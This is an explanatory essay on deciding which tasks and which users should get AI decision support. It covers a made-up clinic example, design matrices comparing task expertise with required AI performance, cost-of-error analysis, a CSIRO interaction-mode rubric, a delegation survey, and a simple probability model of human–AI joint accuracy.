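# Matching AI performance to user expertise when choosing tasks for AI support

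## What does it mean to match an AI system to its user's expertise?

Matching AI performance to user expertise is a way of deciding which tasks should get AI support, and for whom. Designers and managers compare an AI system's actual or required accuracy with the skill a task demands or a particular user has. AI support here means that the system gives a person advice, a draft or information, and the person makes the final decision.

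Suppose a clinic has a model that correctly predicts whether a patient has a disease in 75% of cases. On their own, students are right 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, while junior doctors are right 68% of the time and specialists 88%. The clinic's manager has to decide who should see the model's advice and for which tasks. She could show it to everyone, or only to the students, who have the most to gain. Or, instead of using the model for diagnosis, she could use it to suggest which scans a doctor should read first, where a mistake usually causes only a delay.

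The clinic is made up, but its numbers come from an experiment in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) with 58 players of Stall Catchers. In this online game, volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and marking each vessel as flowing or stalled. The researchers simulated an AI assistant and fixed its accuracy at 75%. The players' unaided scores fell into three clusters, centred on 51%, 68% and 88%.

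### Accuracy, skill and what a task needs

Model accuracy is the share of cases the AI gets right when it works alone on the task. It does not distinguish between types of error. Inkpen and colleagues made three versions of their assistant, each right on 30 of 40 clips, 20 of which showed stalled vessels. One version missed nine stalls and raised one false alarm, another missed one stall and raised nine false alarms, and the third made five errors of each type. All three were 75% accurate, but a clinic dealing with a dangerous disease would badly want to know which one it had bought.

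User expertise is how skilled a particular user is at the task. One way to measure it is baseline accuracy, the share of cases the user gets right without AI support. Medical researchers mostly use years of experience or level of training instead, according to the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which found 34 studies of expertise, each with a different definition of an expert. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses perceived expertise, so its "experts" are people who feel competent, whether or not they have credentials. Of these measures, only baseline accuracy is on the same scale as model accuracy. A manager who wants to compare the two has to test people, because job grades don't show who gets 68% of cases right and who gets 88%.

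Task expertise is how much skill a task demands of a person who does it unaided. Yildirim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts*, judge it against a typical adult. Diagnosing cancer takes more expertise than a typical adult has, parking a car takes about as much, and counting somebody's steps takes so little that a child could do it. In the clinic, the scan demands the same high task expertise whether a student or a specialist reads it. User expertise varies, so a rule about hard and easy tasks doesn't help the manager choose between students and specialists. People at different levels also want different things from an AI on the same work. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from workplace AI, experts asked for compressed signals that could quickly support or challenge their judgement, while less experienced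 workers needed longer rationales they could learn from.

Required performance is the lowest quality at which users find the AI useful for a task, regardless of what the model achieves. In speech recognition, for example, Yildirim and colleagues put typical accuracy at 90–95%, or about one wrong word per sentence. They count voicemail transcripts among the uses where moderate performance, which they define as below 90%, is enough, so a typical recogniser is better than voicemail requires. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contrasts voicemail with court transcripts, where precise wording is crucial and moderate performance is inadequate. The same recogniser can therefore be good enough for voicemail but not for court. Saxena and colleagues, who reviewed 774 cases of AI in use, use the term "AI mismatch" for a system whose realistic performance falls short of what the task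 requires, and they argue that teams should check for this shortfall before they build anything. By the same reasoning, whether 75% is good enough for the clinic depends on the task.

### When the user and the AI disagree

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the AI when it is right. The table shows where each can occur on a yes-or-no question. The counts are for 100 cases and the 75% model, assuming the user and the AI make mistakes independently.

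| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User alone right** | They agree, correctly. Student: 38 cases. Specialist: 66. | Over-reliance, if the user switches to the AI's answer. Student: 13. Specialist: 22. |
| **User alone wrong** | Under-reliance, if the user keeps the original answer. Student: 37. Specialist: 9. | They agree, and the advice confirms the mistake. Student: 12. Specialist: 3. |

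The advice could correct an error by the student in 37 cases and cause one in 13. For the specialist, the figures are 9 and 22. Joint accuracy depends on how often the user chooses correctly when they and the AI disagree, so a specialist who recognises bad advice makes no new errors in those 22 cases.

The bottom right cell, where the user and the AI are both wrong, is hard to classify. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice, which would include cases where the user was about to make the same mistake anyway. But in those cases an observer cannot tell whether the advice had any effect. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) places appropriate reliance in the two cells where the user and the AI disagree: the user starts out wrong and follows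 correct advice, or starts out right and ignores incorrect advice.

Higher accuracy with AI help doesn't prove that users are relying on the AI appropriately. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin-disease diagnosis in which non-experts became more accurate with AI help, largely because they deferred to it. They trusted its language-model explanations whether these were right or wrong. Students at the clinic could do the same and appear to be doing well until they saw a kind of patient for whom the model performed badly. It is hard to judge from the literature on reliance how far such findings apply to specialists, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

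Engineers had to divide work between people and machines long before machine learning. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that performs a function a human used to carry out. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), named three ways in which this division goes wrong. Misuse is relying too much on automation, disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance.

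The table does not include abuse, which is the manager's error and could happen when the clinic chooses who gets the model. Parasuraman and Riley also traced much disuse to false alarms, which accumulate when designers forget how rare a condition is. Suppose that 40 of the clinic's next 1,000 patients have the disease, and that the model correctly classifies 75% of the ill patients and 75% of the healthy ones. It will flag 30 ill patients and 240 healthy ones. Eight in nine flags will be false, so a doctor could reasonably stop reading them after a week.

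### Better than either alone

Complementarity means that the person with AI support does better than either the person or the AI alone. If *A* stands for accuracy, the condition is

*A*(user with AI) > max(*A*(user alone), *A*(AI alone)).

This standard is hard to meet. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list several earlier experiments that missed it. In one, AI support raised people's scores at spotting deceptive hotel reviews from 51.1% to 74.6%, but the AI alone scored 87.0%.

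Whether that counts as failure depends on what else the clinic could do. Where law or ethics forbids the AI to decide by itself, the useful comparison is between the user with support and the same user without it. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, treat complementarity as the goal in all cases, since otherwise one could rely on people alone or on AI alone, but in such a setting the AI alone is not an option. Complementarity is also a relative standard, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, and a poor user with a poor model can meet it by doing slightly better together than either would alone. A student who reached 76% with the clinic's model would achieve complementarity and still get almost one patient in four wrong.

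The table's counts rested on independent mistakes, and in practice a doctor and a model often look at the same test results. Information overlap is the share of what the AI draws on that the user already knows. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a theory around it. They define the value of a piece of information, *v*, as the most it could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if that person used it perfectly. The AI's worth to a given user is then its marginal value,

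*v*(AI | human) = *v*(AI and human together) − *v*(human alone),

which can be close to zero for a very accurate AI if the user already has the same evidence. High overlap brings a further hazard. People tend to treat the advice as a second, independent opinion, and so they count the shared evidence twice. A doctor who has read a worrying blood test, and then sees a model raise the alarm because of that blood test, ends up surer than she should be.

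### Three claims under one name

"Match the AI to the user's expertise" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together:

- (a) Choose tasks where moderate performance is already useful.
- (b) Give an AI to users whose accuracy is close to its own.
- (c) The more expert the user, the better the AI must be.

Claim (a) comes from Yildirim and colleagues, who sorted 40 common AI features on a grid by task expertise and required performance. They concluded that design teams should look for places where a mediocre model still creates value. The claim is about tasks and what people need from them, and it doesn't account for how skilled a particular user is. *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models* (2025) notes that this line of work deals almost entirely with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one job.

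The closest thing to a source for claim (b) is a design choice in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They observed that in earlier studies the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised, so people may well have made the same mistakes as the AI and been unable to catch them. They therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of an average participant, to leave more room for complementarity. They did not say that equal accuracy guarantees complementarity, and they allowed that a much weaker partner can be valuable if its errors are independent. They chose the conditions where an effect would be easiest to see, which is not enough to support a rule for assigning software to users.

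Claim (c) is closer to common sense, since a specialist has less to learn from a mediocre adviser than a student does. The theory of Amin and colleagues contains a version of it, in which a weak AI makes its user worse through double-counting at intermediate levels of overlap, and only a sufficiently capable AI is worth having. If experts already know more of what the AI draws on, they would need a stronger AI. Even a stronger AI may not be enough. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) compared several designs of AI adviser on heart-disease, credit and personnel data. The commonly used "task-only" design lost the most value, even when the AI was more accurate than the expert it advised.

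Experts also don't seem to put more weight on performance when they choose a system. In *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems*, a survey of 120 users about tools that forecast equipment failure, performance carried 61% of the weight for people with low expertise and 58% for people with high expertise. This is weak evidence against (c), because the survey measured how people trade performance off against effort and transparency, and we can infer little from that about how good an AI they need.

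In the clinic example, the three claims lead to different decisions. Under (b), near-equal accuracy, the 75% model should go to the junior doctors at 68% and not to the students, who are 24 points below it. Under (c), a higher standard for experts, the students are the clearest choice because the standard for them is lowest. If the vendor raises the model's accuracy to 95%, it should move from the junior doctors to the specialists under (b), while the case for giving it to everyone gets stronger under (c). Claim (a) doesn't determine who should get the model. Under (a), the 75% model might be acceptable for suggesting the order in which doctors read scans but not for sending patients home, whoever is on duty. Evidence for one claim can therefore have no bearing on the other two, so the later sections test each separately.

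## What do the published guidelines for choosing tasks say?

Claim (a), that teams should look for tasks where a mediocre model is already useful, grew out of research on why AI projects fail. Yildirim and colleagues, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, cite a failure rate above 85% and blame much of it on the choice of project. Data scientists propose systems that nobody wants, while designers, who often join after the project has been chosen, propose ones that can't be built. Both groups overlook simple uses of AI that would be useful immediately.

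The team first spent four years collecting 40 working AI features from 14 industries, including spam filters, predictive maintenance, résumé screening, drug discovery and weather prediction. They left out any feature that only one company offered, because they saw a feature's presence at multiple companies as a "soft guarantee" that others could build it and make money from it. They then reduced the 40 features to eight basic capabilities, such as detecting, forecasting and generating, and put these on slides for designers.

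The slides did not do what the team had hoped in a pilot. Ten students of human–computer interaction spent two hours inventing AI features for a ride-hailing service and a holiday-rental service, first without the slides and then with them. The slides widened the range of ideas, but almost none of the ideas from either round would have been easy to build, and most would have taken a lot of work for little value. For example, several students wanted to predict whether a rider or traveller would cancel. Cancellations are a nuisance for the business, but they are too uncertain for a model to forecast well. The team had planned a full study with professional designers, but instead went back to ask what had gone wrong.

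Two of the students said the examples on the slides had made them think of cases where an AI with moderate performance would still be useful because it was fast. Google had made a similar point in its staff training, comparing AI to an island of drunk people who can get through an enormous amount of work as long as nobody expects much intelligence from them. With these ideas in mind, the researchers rated their 40 features again, this time by how skilled a person would have to be to do the task and how well the AI would have to perform.

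### The matrix

The result is a three-by-three grid. The vertical axis shows whether a task needs more expertise than a typical adult has, about as much, or less. The horizontal axis shows whether the required performance is moderate (below 90% accuracy), good (90–99%) or excellent (above 99%). This axis is labelled "AI performance", which is easy to mistake for model accuracy. The expertise ratings ignore speed and scale, so counting someone's steps all day is rated as a child's task, even though no child would keep counting for that long.

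The corners of the grid hold very different products:

| | Moderate performance is enough | Excellent performance is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **More expertise than a typical adult** | Language translation: a rough version is often better than none | Detecting cancer in a medical image |
| **Less expertise than a typical adult** | Step counter: the user only wants to compare one day with another | Unlocking a phone by face |

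Of the 40 features, 25 were in the moderate column. Only a few needed excellent performance on an expert task, yet the students had mostly aimed at hard problems where the AI would have to be nearly perfect. Yildirim and colleagues based their guideline, claim (a), on this contrast.

The examples suggest several reasons why moderate performance can be enough, and a manager can check for each of them. Users wouldn't type out a voicemail themselves, so they compare a flawed transcript with no transcript at all. A step counter that misses a tenth of the steps every day still shows correctly which days were more active. A smart speaker can mishear a word and still select the right prepared answer. These reasons have little to do with how hard the task is for a person, so the vertical axis is less informative than it looks.

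### Two workshops in intensive care

The team then tried the guideline on intensive care, where mistakes can kill. They joined a group of clinicians and data scientists who had records from 39 intensive care units in 18 hospitals, and ran two workshops with 15 to 17 people each.

The first followed ordinary design practice. Clinicians recalled what annoyed or worried them at work, and everyone imagined AI that might help. Almost none of the resulting ideas would be easy to build, and only about half seemed relevant to critical care. Most were for tasks that require expertise and excellent AI performance. One idea was to predict the right dose of sedative for a patient on a ventilator. Too little causes pain and anxiety, while too much risks delirium and lasting psychological harm. Even highly trained staff find it hard to choose the dose, and the data to train a good model may not exist.

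The second workshop opened with slides on seven AI capabilities, each with an everyday example such as a spam filter or automatic sentence completion. None of the examples was medical, and most needed only moderate performance. When somebody proposed a system that would have to be nearly perfect, the facilitators asked where a weaker one would still help. This time the group proposed several ideas that promised high value for little effort. A physician remembered that Amazon moves stock towards customers before they order it, and the clinicians pointed out that drugs can take hours to arrive from the hospital pharmacy. A model could use patient records to predict which drugs a ward would need the next day. If the prediction was wrong, the staff would order the drug themselves, as they do now.

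The cause of the improvement is unclear. Both workshops drew participants from the same team of 22, so many had already had practice by the second. The slides, the everyday examples and the pushback were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated. The facilitators also steered people away from ideas that needed near-perfect models, which made a shift towards the moderate column almost certain. The participants judged value and effort themselves, and the evaluation ended with notes on a chart, before anyone had tried to build the pharmacy model or test its predictions.

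Still, the pharmacy idea is good evidence for a modest version of claim (a). The ward, staff and patient records were the same in both workshops, and a task with a low required performance had been there unnoticed. Using the made-up clinic's 75% model to order its reading queue is the same kind of idea.

### How much weight can 25 out of 40 bear?

The count of 25 is the guideline's main quantitative support, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers assigned the ratings through discussion among themselves rather than measuring what users would tolerate. They also concede that the usefulness of a rough translation depends heavily on context. A tourist reading a menu and a lawyer reading a contract would probably put translation in different columns.

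The sample also contains only successful products, so it can't show that moderate performance requirements make success more likely. That would require knowing how common such requirements are among failed products. Suppose companies had attempted 1,000 AI features, 625 of which needed only moderate performance, and required performance had no effect on which ones succeeded. A random sample of 40 successful features would still contain about 25 that needed only moderate performance, the same count as in the matrix.

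Another problem is that Yildirim and colleagues use speech recognition transcripts as a leading example of moderate performance being enough, although the typical accuracy of 90–95% belongs in the "good" bin. The example could still hold if voicemail needs less than 90% and happens to get more, but there is no evidence for that lower requirement. Users are content with 90–95%, and nobody lowered the accuracy to find the point at which users would give up on the product. If a product succeeds at 93%, we know only that it needs 93% or less. The same is true of every feature whose rating is based on its success in the market.

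Many of the 40 features automate a task instead of advising a person, such as a phone that unlocks by face recognition or a car that parks itself. The published count does not separate these from systems that leave the final decision to a person, which makes it less useful to a manager choosing where to add AI support. The ratings also leave out speed and scale, so the matrix does not capture what made the best workshop ideas valuable. The researchers note that the tasks in those ideas were often not difficult, just too tedious to do for every patient in time.

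Finally, the matrix ignores the user's skill. Translation sits in one cell whether the user speaks no French or translates French for a living, although the first user may welcome a rough draft that the second would discard. The count therefore gives some support to claim (a) but has no bearing on claim (b), that an AI should be given to users who are about as accurate as it is. Testing claim (b) requires experiments on users of differing skill.

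### Pre-trained models and the expert's standard

Nearly all of the 40 features were narrow AI. *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models* repeats the exercise for large language models and other generative systems, which a team can try on a new task without first collecting data and training a model. The researchers first built their own prototypes, trying to get models to comment on posters, scan résumés, analyse tables and tidy up references. Every attempt fell short, often by creating more work than it saved. Those failures are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026, but they led the researchers to ask what other people had managed to do with the models instead of what the models could do.

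They chose 85 applications from papers at two conferences on human–computer interaction. They avoided commercial products because investors were subsidizing services sold below cost, so popularity was poor evidence that a product was worth what it cost to run. For each application, they inferred task expertise and required performance from the published description. Required performance depends heavily on the exact task. In their example, finding one picture of a cat in a large collection requires only moderate performance, but finding every picture of a cat requires excellent performance.

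None of the 85 applications needed excellent performance, and only three involved tasks below the level of a typical adult. Most of the rest were spread evenly from expert tasks where moderate performance was enough to typical-adult tasks that needed good performance.

Among these applications, the harder tasks have lower requirements for the AI. This seems to count against claim (c), that the more expert the user, the better the AI must be. A manager who read (c) as a rule about tasks, and so kept AI out of expert work until the models were nearly perfect, would have ruled out many of these applications.

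Claim (c), however, is about users, and a task that requires expertise can have a novice user. The applications include a tool that suggests colour schemes for a room and one that helps children learn to program. Interior design takes expertise, but a homeowner with none may be easy to please, which would fit (c). A professional designer might want much more from the same tool, and the matrix has no place to record this difference between users.

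The form of the output also matters. Many of the applications present several versions and let the user choose, a pattern the researchers call the "dessert cart". The colour tool offers eight palettes at a time. If each palette had an independent 30% chance of pleasing the user, the probability that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. The true figure would be lower because palettes from one model will resemble each other, but a user who can recognise a good option still doesn't need most of the options to be good. Diagnosis is different, because the patient has one disease and a doctor given eight candidates still has to work out which it is.

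The absence of applications that need excellent performance may also reflect where the researchers looked. Of the 85 applications, 26 were for leisure and 21 for education, but only five were for healthcare and none for finance, government or transport. People who build prototypes for a design conference have good reason to avoid tasks where a mistake is dangerous. The paper also describes its ratings, which were modelled on the earlier matrix, as "collective, subjective inferences". The 85 cases therefore show that many expert tasks have uses for AI with moderate performance, but not how common such uses are across the economy.

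### When mistakes are expensive

Saxena and colleagues addressed one of these gaps by including failures. Of their 774 cases, 261 were incidents in which AI caused harm, mostly taken from public databases. The others were 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. They excluded deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography, because they were interested in systems that went wrong even when people used them as intended.

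Many of the harmful systems needed high performance but delivered only moderate or good performance. This comparison, which the 40 successful features could not provide, points towards claim (a). But incident databases are also biased. A face recogniser that leads to a wrongful arrest is more likely to get into the news than a recommender that a company quietly drops after six months. Tasks with serious consequences will therefore be over-represented among the recorded failures, regardless of how often each kind of project fails.

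The team used the cases to build seven matrices for judging an idea before anyone writes code. Three compare expected performance with what the task needs, the need to perform equally well for different groups of people, and the severity of mistakes. The other four help make those judgements by covering data quality, important facts missing from the data, how many errors users expect, and how easily somebody can find and fix them.

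The required-performance matrix corrects the ambiguity in the earlier grid by using separate axes for the performance a task requires and the performance AI can achieve. For example, unlocking a phone with face recognition requires excellent performance, and systems achieve it because they only have to compare one face at close range with one stored face. Saxena and colleagues liken this to a bartender checking a customer against an ID card. Police surveillance with face recognition also requires excellent performance, but systems fall short because they must pick a person out of many, often from a bad angle in poor light. Of the two, only phone unlocking is a good project.

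A team uses the cost-of-errors matrix to compare how severe mistakes would be with how often it expects them. Frequent mistakes are tolerable when Spotify recommends songs, because listeners can skip the ones they dislike. At the other extreme, even rare mistakes may be too many if they make a self-driving car crash at high speed.

The guidelines put no numbers on this trade-off, but the arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *b* the benefit of a correct output and *c* the cost of a wrong one, both measured against having no AI. If the user acts on every output, the AI is worth having when

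*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

An AI with 90% accuracy breaks even when one mistake undoes the gains from nine correct outputs, and one with 99% accuracy breaks even when a mistake undoes the gains from 99. These accuracy levels are the borders of the bins in the earlier matrix. By this calculation, moderate performance is enough for tasks where a mistake undoes fewer than nine successes. Asking people who do the work how many successes one mistake would undo is probably easier than asking them for a percentage.

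The team uses the error-detection matrix to consider how easily a person can notice an error and how much effort it takes to fix. A spelling mistake in a document is easy to notice and correct. Errors in a legal motion drafted with ChatGPT are harder to deal with, both to notice and to fix, because the motion may cite cases that don't exist. A lawyer has to check every citation and argument to find them, which uses up the time saved on drafting.

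Checking changes the arithmetic in two ways. If the user catches a share *d* of the errors before they do damage, and checking costs *k* per output, the AI is worth having when

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *c* − *k* > 0.

If a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a correct output does good, the AI needs to be 99% accurate when nobody checks its work. If a user catches nine in ten errors with negligible effort, the AI needs to be only about 91% accurate. But if the effort of checking an output is as great as the benefit of a correct one, as it may be with the legal motion, no level of accuracy is high enough as long as the user checks every output.

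User expertise matters here too, although none of the matrices has an axis for it. An expert will usually catch more errors than a novice and catch them faster, so an expert may be able to work with a worse AI. That is the reverse of claim (c). At the language-learning company Duolingo, for example, teaching experts have a language model generate sentences for exercises and often keep the best three out of ten. That 30% hit rate is good enough for the experts, but it would be far too low for a learner who saw all ten sentences. The science and technology website Gizmodo, by contrast, let a bot publish entertainment articles without an editor checking them, and the articles contained many factual errors. Both companies used language models to write text, but Duolingo could accept more errors from its model because experts checked the text before the public saw it.

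Claim (c) can still be right about other tasks. Duolingo's experts can judge a sentence at a glance, but a specialist may need as long to verify a diagnosis as to make one. Expertise lowers the standard that the AI has to meet when checking is quick, but if checking takes a long time, the expert gains little from a mediocre AI and might as well do the work alone. The guidelines give a team reason to ask how quickly its experts can check the AI's output, but they contain no measurements of how well experts or novices catch errors in practice.

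### One county, two predictions

Two systems from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, illustrate claim (a) most clearly. Both use public records to predict whether a child will be placed in foster care, and those records are incomplete, out of date and biased against poor families.

The first, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, produces a risk score when someone phones in a report of maltreatment, and a hotline worker uses the score to help decide whether the county should investigate. Above a certain score, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. A false alarm can contribute to breaking up a family without cause, and a missed case can end in a child's death. The second, Hello Baby, uses its prediction to decide which parents of newborns are offered extra help. A family flagged wrongly can decline the offer, and one the model misses can still use the basic services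 the county offers everyone.

Saxena and colleagues judge that the screening tool needs excellent performance, which its data cannot support, but that Hello Baby is useful with moderate performance. The two predictions are very similar, but the county used the second for a decision where mistakes do little harm. A manager with a mediocre model can often find a similar use for it, which may be quicker than improving the model.

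The comparison is less convincing as a test of the matrices. The screening tool had already drawn heavy criticism when the researchers plotted it, and in their other two comparisons they also knew which system had caused trouble. They argue that a team could have seen the mismatch before development, but a team that didn't know the outcome might have placed the systems in different cells. The matrices have no numerical thresholds, and the researchers deliberately left each team to decide what counts as a severe mistake. They gathered comments from about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers while developing the matrices, but did not compare teams that used them with teams that didn't.

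### Low risk of what?

The Human-Computer Interaction Institute has since turned the guideline into the *AI Brainstorming Kit*, a free set of workshop materials based on the 40 features. The kit is intended to help teams find "low-risk, high-value" ideas.

Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) qualify that promise in *Making the Right Thing*, a follow-up from the same research circle. They list four ways an AI project can fail: it costs more than it earns, the model never gets good enough, users don't want it, or it does unacceptable harm. They write that looking for tasks that need only moderate performance reduces the second and third risks but does not address the other two. The pharmacy model from the intensive-care workshop could work as intended and still cost more to maintain than the saved waiting time is worth. A system that screens job applicants could satisfy its users while treating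 some applicants unfairly.

Jung and colleagues therefore looked at the step after brainstorming, when a team must pick one of its ideas. They designed a procedure in which people from different disciplines compare 10 to 20 ideas side by side within two hours, weighing the benefits against all four risks. The professionals who tried it were willing to discuss ethical problems that early and could agree on ideas with low risk and high benefit. They also said that they rarely brainstorm new products, so if they are typical, a better brainstorming method will reach few of the people who decide what gets built.

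Jodi Forlizzi and John Zimmerman of Carnegie Mellon co-wrote all four papers, and the later papers borrow the first one's matrix. The papers' agreement about moderate performance is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be. Researchers elsewhere have approached the choice of tasks in other ways, which don't focus mainly on the AI's performance.

### A rubric without the AI's ability

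In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, more or less assume that AI will be used and focus on how. They distinguish three modes. In automation, the AI does the whole task, including any decision. In augmentation, the AI gives information or a recommendation and a person decides. In collaboration, the person and the AI go back and forth, each adjusting to the other's latest contribution. Augmentation and collaboration both count as AI support, provided that the person has the final say.

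Their rubric has 18 criteria, drawn from decades of research on automation. Eight describe the task, such as how complex, variable and uncertain it is and whether it relies on knowledge that experts can't easily write down. Six concern the workers, including whether they need to keep their skills and whether they enjoy the work. The other four cover the reasons for wanting AI, such as a need to work faster or to discover something new. Each answer earns 0 points if it favours automation, 2 if it favours keeping a person involved and 4 if it favours collaboration. The team weighted the points by importance and added them up.

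They tried the rubric on nine tasks from three kinds of scientific work, using interviews with 24 experts. Photographing museum specimens had the lowest total, 16, which made it a candidate for automation. The team judged the five tasks that scored between 24 and 30 to be suited to augmentation, and the three that scored 35 to be suited to collaboration. One of those three was choosing the next round of experimental conditions for growing a protein crystal. Even specialists do this by trial and error because nobody fully understands what makes a crystal form.

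The score does not account for how well the AI can do any of these tasks. Irons and colleagues declared AI capability outside their scope, along with practical matters such as whether training data exist. As a result, the ratings don't go out of date when a better model appears, but the rubric can recommend close collaboration with an AI that has nothing useful to contribute. The Carnegie Mellon guidelines would advise against a task as uncertain as choosing crystal conditions, at least if the AI had to get the answer right. The CSIRO rubric rates the same task as one of the best for a person and an AI to work on together. The two can be reconciled if the AI's job is to search the literature and suggest options, because the AI doesn't have to perform nearly as well to do that as to pick the right conditions. Neither guideline explains this, so a manager would have to notice it unaided.

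The scoring has problems too. Two researchers rated each task, and on about 20% of the scores they gave opposite answers (yes versus no, or low versus high), which they settled by discussion. They set no cut-off points in advance and identified the three groups by looking at the totals. Adding up points also lets minor criteria outweigh a major one. For example, the team rated photographing specimens as high-stakes, but it still came out as the task to automate. They acknowledge that some criteria, such as an ethical reason to keep a person in charge, might have to override the total, and they suggest that the list may be more useful as a prompt for discussion than as a formula.

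The rubric's criteria on unwritten knowledge and on keeping skills alive both involve expertise. Under each, more expertise counts in favour of keeping a person involved. Expertise does not change the standard the AI must reach, so the rubric provides no evidence for or against claim (c).

### What people want to hand over

All these guidelines rely on researchers' judgements of what a task needs. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked members of the public instead. They drew up 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to breaking up with a romantic partner, and collected about 1,000 responses from American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each respondent rated one task for difficulty, risk and trust in the AI, and chose how much AI involvement they would want on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (full automation). Half imagined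 asking somebody else to do the task, while the rest imagined doing it themselves and also rated how motivated they would be.

The most popular choice was 2, in which the person leads and the AI assists. None of the 100 tasks had an average preference for full automation. Respondents wanted AI in a supporting role even for expert work. For diagnosing cancer, where they had little trust in the AI's ability, the average was still 2.0.

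The best predictor of how much people would delegate was their trust in the AI's ability to do the task, with a correlation of 0.59 when somebody else would do the task and 0.52 when they would do it themselves. The expertise that the task required was a poor predictor, with a correlation of −0.12 in the first case, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests, and no significant correlation in the second. Squaring the correlations for the first case shows that trust could account for about 35% of the variation and expertise for between 1% and 2%. People were more reluctant to delegate tasks that called for social skills or creativity than tasks that called for training.

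On this evidence, the vertical axis of the Carnegie Mellon matrix is therefore a bad guide to what people will accept. The horizontal axis may be a better guide, but it measures the performance a task requires rather than people's trust in the AI's ability, and the two could favor different tasks. A team that picks a task because a moderately capable AI would be useful there still has to persuade people to use it when they know its limits.

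The survey has obvious weaknesses. Each version had only about five responses per task, and respondents barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.17 when imagining somebody else doing the task and 0.06 when imagining themselves. Each respondent rated both trust and delegation within five minutes, which tends to inflate the correlation between the two. The answers also date from 2019, before most of the public had used a language model. If trust in the AI's ability drives these preferences, they have probably changed since.

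Some of the answers have little to do with AI's ability and may have changed less. Respondents would hand over more of scheduling an important business meeting to AI (an average of 3.0) than of reading bedtime stories to their child (1.8). They thought AI was about equally capable of both and saw the meeting as riskier, but they wanted to read the stories themselves.

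## In theory, when does an AI of a given accuracy help a user of a given skill?

The guidelines leave out how skilled the user is, so the clinic's manager can't use them to work out which doctors would benefit from the 75% model. She can get a first answer with simple probability if she knows what each doctor does when the model disagrees with them.

### Two answers and independent mistakes

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has a disease. Let *h* be the user's accuracy alone and *a* the AI's. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *c* be the chance that the user switches to the AI's answer when the AI is correct, and *w* the chance that the user switches when the AI is wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the accuracy of the user with AI support as

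*J* = *ha* + *a*(1 − *h*)*c* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*).

The first term covers cases where the user and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where the AI corrects the user's mistake, and the third covers cases where the user rejects bad advice. Under-reliance means a low *c*, and over-reliance means a high *w*. The formula holds if the user and the AI make mistakes independently and the user never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

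A manager learns very little from how often her doctors end up agreeing with the model, because that rate combines *c* and *w*. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a user who follows it two-thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy is 100% if the user overrides only wrong recommendations, but 33% if the user overrides only correct ones.

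Without support the user scores *h*. Subtracting *h* from *J* leaves *a*(1 − *h*)*c* − *h*(1 − *a*)*w*, the mistakes that the AI corrects minus the mistakes that it causes. Support therefore beats the user alone when

*c*/*w* > [*h*/(1 − *h*)] / [*a*/(1 − *a*)].

The right-hand side is the user's odds of being right divided by the AI's odds. An accuracy of 75%, for example, is odds of 3 to 1. The same subtraction with *a* in place of *h* gives the condition for beating the AI alone, which has the inverse on the right:

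(1 − *w*)/(1 − *c*) > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] / [*h*/(1 − *h*)].

The table applies both conditions to the 75% model and the clinic's three skill levels, which come from the Stall Catchers players. The last two rows are calculated on the assumption that everybody follows 80% of the correct advice they disagree with and 40% of the wrong advice.

| | Student (51%) | Junior doctor (68%) | Specialist (88%) |
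|---|---|---|---|
| To beat the user alone, *c*/*w* must exceed | 0.35 | 0.71 | 2.44 |
| To beat the AI alone, (1 − *w*)/(1 − *c*) must exceed | 2.88 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| Joint accuracy if *c* = 80% and *w* = 40% | 75.3% | 80.4% | 86.4% |
| Change from the better of the two | +0.3 points | +5.4 points | −1.6 points |

The student's first threshold is so low that the student would gain accuracy even if they were twice as likely to follow bad advice as good advice. The specialist has to be much more selective, because the model is wrong about 70% of the time when it disagrees with her. Being twice as likely to follow it when it is right as when it is wrong would still lower her accuracy.

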